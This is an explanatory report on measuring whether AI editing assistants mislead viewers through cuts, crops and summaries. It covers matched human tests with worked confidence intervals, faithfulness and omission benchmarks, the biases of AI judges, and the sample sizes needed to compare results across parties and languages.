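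Suppose 200 people watch the councillor's full answer about the clinic, and another 200 watch the clip that ends at "clinic". The tester asks whether the councillor supports closure. In the first group 60 people (30%) say yes, and in the second 124 (62%) do, a difference of 32 percentage points. Another 400 people would give slightly different answers, so the tester also calculates a 95% interval:

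> standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 200) = √0.002228 ≈ 0.0472
>
> margin = 1.96 × 0.0472 ≈ 0.093
>
> interval = 0.32 ± 0.093, or about 23 to 41 points

Even at the low end, the clip gives nearly one viewer in four an impression that the full answer would not have given them.

The test needs the group that saw the source. Almost a third of that group also said yes, perhaps because they paid more attention to the promise than to the condition. A tester who surveyed only the clip's viewers would wrongly attribute all 62% to the edit. The tester should also count "cannot tell" separately from "no".

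Showing that a control edit is harmless takes more people. If 30% say yes after the source and 33% after the edit, with 200 people in each group, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 12 percentage points. The edit could have no effect, or it could shift answers by 10 points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 660 people per group.

The tester should choose the main question before collecting answers. With 20 questions, about one will show a statistically significant difference by chance, even if the edit changed nothing.

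Running this test on every edit by every assistant would be expensive. A cheaper method is to test the sources once, by comparing each with a copy that lacks the chosen element. With 50 people per group, 200 sources need 20,000 viewings, or 1,000 people who each judge 20 items. With groups this size, the councillor's interval would widen to about 13 to 51 points, still clearly above zero. The tester can drop any pair in which the risky cut is harmless or the control misleads people. After that, the tester can often just check whether an assistant kept the element, and people need to look only for other faults.

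### Leaderboards for summaries

The best-known public rankings of faithfulness cover only summaries. The software company Vectara has models summarize more than 7,700 articles in at most a fifth of their original length. A detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination:

> hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 / articles summarized

A model can decline to summarize an article without raising its rate, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarized.

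When the current version launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. The newer and more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. Rates were generally higher for long or complex articles. The problem persists in later models. One of the newest had a rate of 19.2% on the October 2026 leaderboard that Hobbs and Hinson cite.

A low error rate in Vectara's test is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks, because Vectara describes no score for omissions. The rate also counts a summary with one small error the same as a summary with five serious ones. All the errors are identified by a single detector, which Vectara sells, so the detector's mistakes make the rate less accurate.

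FaithBench instead used human annotators to label summaries by ten models, focusing on those where automatic detectors disagreed most. The annotators sorted hallucinations into unwanted ones, benign ones, which add something true that a reader would accept, and questionable ones, which people might classify differently. An editor could use the same categories to judge a caption that adds a politician's job title.

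GPT-4o had the lowest rate of the ten models, but all of them are now old. The results also don't show how often ordinary summaries go wrong, because the annotators looked for difficult cases. FaithBench's categories describe things a summary contains, so they don't cover omissions either.

### Tests for omissions, quotations and video

Researchers have recently begun to test for omissions, mostly in text. AbsenceBench measures whether a model notices missing lines but not whether the lines mattered. *OmitEHR* (2026), which looks for gaps in AI summaries of hospital records, makes both judgments separately:

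> omissions = the K most important sentences in the record that the summary doesn't cover

If K is 20 and the summary covers 16 of those sentences, the doctor has four to review. A larger K catches more omissions but gives the doctor more to read.

The method learns which sentences are important from clinicians' past summaries. That suits hospitals, where the same kinds of fact matter repeatedly. But in an edit, a sentence's importance depends on what else is included. For example, the words "if the county pays for a new one" are vital in a clip that includes the councillor's promise but irrelevant in one about the library.

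*COVERAGE-TRACE* comes closer to matched editing cases. In 24 of its 80 pairs, one summary keeps a qualification and the other drops it. The remaining pairs concern reasons for decisions, quantities, and facts about timing, cause or comparison. The best existing checker in the comparison scored only 0.640, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The new method did better, but its score fell to about 0.6 after the researchers adjusted for its reaction to harmless rewording.

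The closest test for quotations uses scientific citations. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) gives a model a passage that cites a paper, along with evidence from that paper, and has it judge whether the evidence justifies the passage. Its error categories include overgeneralization and partly supported claims. But citations usually paraphrase, and the harder problem for an editor is a quotation that is exact but misleading. No public benchmark appears to test for such quotations.

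*When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EVID-Bench, which tests models on misleading video. Nine professional editors altered real footage in six ways, such as removing a crucial part or reversing the order of events so that a victim's retaliation looks like an unprovoked attack. The researchers added three kinds of AI-generated change, for a total of 222 videos. Models had to search the web for related footage and explain what was false.

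GPT-5.5 did best, finding 61.4% of the false points and fully explaining 43.2% of the videos. It found 72.9% of the false points in videos with a crucial part removed, compared with 55.3% in those with cause and effect reversed. Each kind had only about 25 videos, so small differences between kinds could be due to chance.

These models had a harder job than an editing assistant, which already has the source. EVID-Bench includes only videos that fooled GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on viewing alone, so the results don't show how often misleading edits fool models in general. Because every video was misleading, the benchmark also can't measure how often a model would wrongly flag a fair edit as misleading.

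Benchmarks of AI editing don't fill the gap. Timeline-Bench doesn't test whether a cut preserves a speaker's position, and MEDit-Bench excludes footage in which speech carries most of the information, such as news broadcasts. But Ogata and colleagues did ask people whether each edit gave enough context for its story. In its edit of "The revenge of the white rabbit", Gemini 3 Pro left out the bullying that provoked the revenge. Raters found its transitions smoother than the professional's (4.00 against 3.33 out of 5) but scored its order of shots far lower (1.67 against 4.33).

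Those raters compared two finished edits and could tell when a story made little sense, but they didn't check either edit against the footage. No public benchmark appears to measure how often an assistant's crops or clips mislead people about the source, so a developer who wants to measure this has to build a test.

### How far to trust AI judges

Testers often ask a language model to judge edits because people are slower and cost more. Ogata and colleagues had a Gemini model compare professional edits with edits by Gemini 3 Pro and choose the one that conveyed its message better. The judge chose the professional edit 55.6% of the time when it came first, but only 20.2% of the time when it came second. The average is 37.9%, which lets the researchers separate two biases:

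> advantage of coming first = (55.6 − 20.2) / 2 = 17.7 points
>
> preference for the AI edit = 50 − 37.9 = 12.1 points

Showing the judge every pair in both orders, and counting a win only if the same edit wins both times, corrects for the advantage of coming first. The judge still preferred the AI edit after this correction, whereas people chose the professional edit in 56.7% of their comparisons. The judge may have favoured work by a related model.

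Asking the same judge again doesn't help much either. Its verdicts matched in 83% to 87% of repeated runs, but it agreed with people only 59.9% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%. The verdicts were about storytelling, which people also disagree on, so a judge might do better on a factual question.

Laban and colleagues tested judges on a more factual task, using documents from DELEGATE-52. They compared general measures of similarity with the benchmark's own scoring programs. Among documents whose length had changed by no more than 20%, ratings by GPT 5.4 had a correlation of 0.474 with the programs' scores, which means they explained roughly 22% of the variation. Simple comparisons of letters or words explained about 16%.

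Across all documents, including badly truncated ones, the figure for GPT 5.4 was about 40%. Severe damage is easy to spot from a document's length. The AI judges tended to overrate documents that looked like the original but contained serious errors. A clip or summary that leaves out one short condition is this kind of edit.

It should help to ask a narrow question, such as whether the edit includes the condition about county money, instead of asking for a score out of 100. The tester can do this in a matched test because they already know which element matters. Laban and colleagues similarly found it easier to have a judge decide whether a model had attempted an instruction than whether it had carried it out correctly.

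A judge can also use human labels for the same source. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, which does this for summaries and for answers based on supplied documents. Before assessing a new response, the judge receives several other models' responses to the source, with the hallucinations labeled by people. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), this method agreed with human labels much more closely than judging without examples or using specially trained detectors. It suits a fixed set of editing sources well, because the tester can collect labels for each source once and reuse them for every new assistant.

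Some human-tested edits should stay hidden from the judge, so that the tester can measure its errors and correct for them:

> true rate = (share the judge rejects − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge catches 80% of misleading edits and wrongly rejects 10% of fair ones. If it rejects 25% of a new assistant's edits, the estimated share of misleading edits is (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 21%.

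The correction can't make a poor judge's results reliable. For some of the judges that Fox and colleagues tested on missing facts, the denominator would be only about 0.09, so an error of one percentage point in the share rejected would move the estimate by 11 percentage points. The correction also assumes that the new assistant makes the same kinds of mistake as the assistants in the human test, so a tester should have people check a sample of each new assistant's edits.

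### Results by group

An acceptable average can hide unequal treatment. If an assistant drops conditions from 5% of statements by one party's politicians and 25% of statements by another's, its average across equal numbers of statements from each party is 15%. A tester should therefore report the four rates separately for different groups of people shown in the sources, and for different languages and political positions. Yee and colleagues' parity ratio for Twitter's cropper is one way to compare these rates.

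For each misleading edit, the tester should also record whether it helps or harms the person shown. An assistant that changes the meaning of 10% of statements from each party could still favor one of them, by making that party's politicians sound more generous and the other's more extreme.

Each language needs its own test cases as well as its own results. An English clip often loses a condition by ending too early, but in Japanese the condition normally comes first, so the risk is that the clip starts too late. A test set translated from English could miss that error.

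Splitting the results takes many more cases. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' true rates, a standard formula gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

> cases per group = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Meaning changed in one group | In the other | Risky sources needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | About 60 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
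| 10% | 15% | About 680 |

A test with 100 risky sources, 50 from each of two parties, could easily miss even a 20-point gap. Detecting a 10-point gap between two parties in each of five languages would take about 2,000 risky sources, plus controls.

Testers can learn more from each source by making two versions that differ only in the detail of interest, as Rickman did with the gender of people in care records. Suppose 200 interviews each have two versions, identical except for the speaker's party. The assistant drops a condition from the speaker's statement in both versions of 16 interviews, in only the party A version of 24, and in only the party B version of 8. It therefore drops the condition in 20% of the party A versions and 12% of the party B versions.

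If party made no difference, the 32 interviews with different results would split about evenly. A split as uneven as 24 to 8 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The 95% interval for the 8-point gap is about 3 to 13 points. It would have been about 1 to 15 points if the tester had used 200 unrelated interviews for each party.

Swapping details is easy in a transcript but harder in a recording or photograph. Changing a face with AI could leave flaws that affect how the assistant crops the image. A tester can instead stage the scene twice, with the people trading places but the camera and lighting unchanged.
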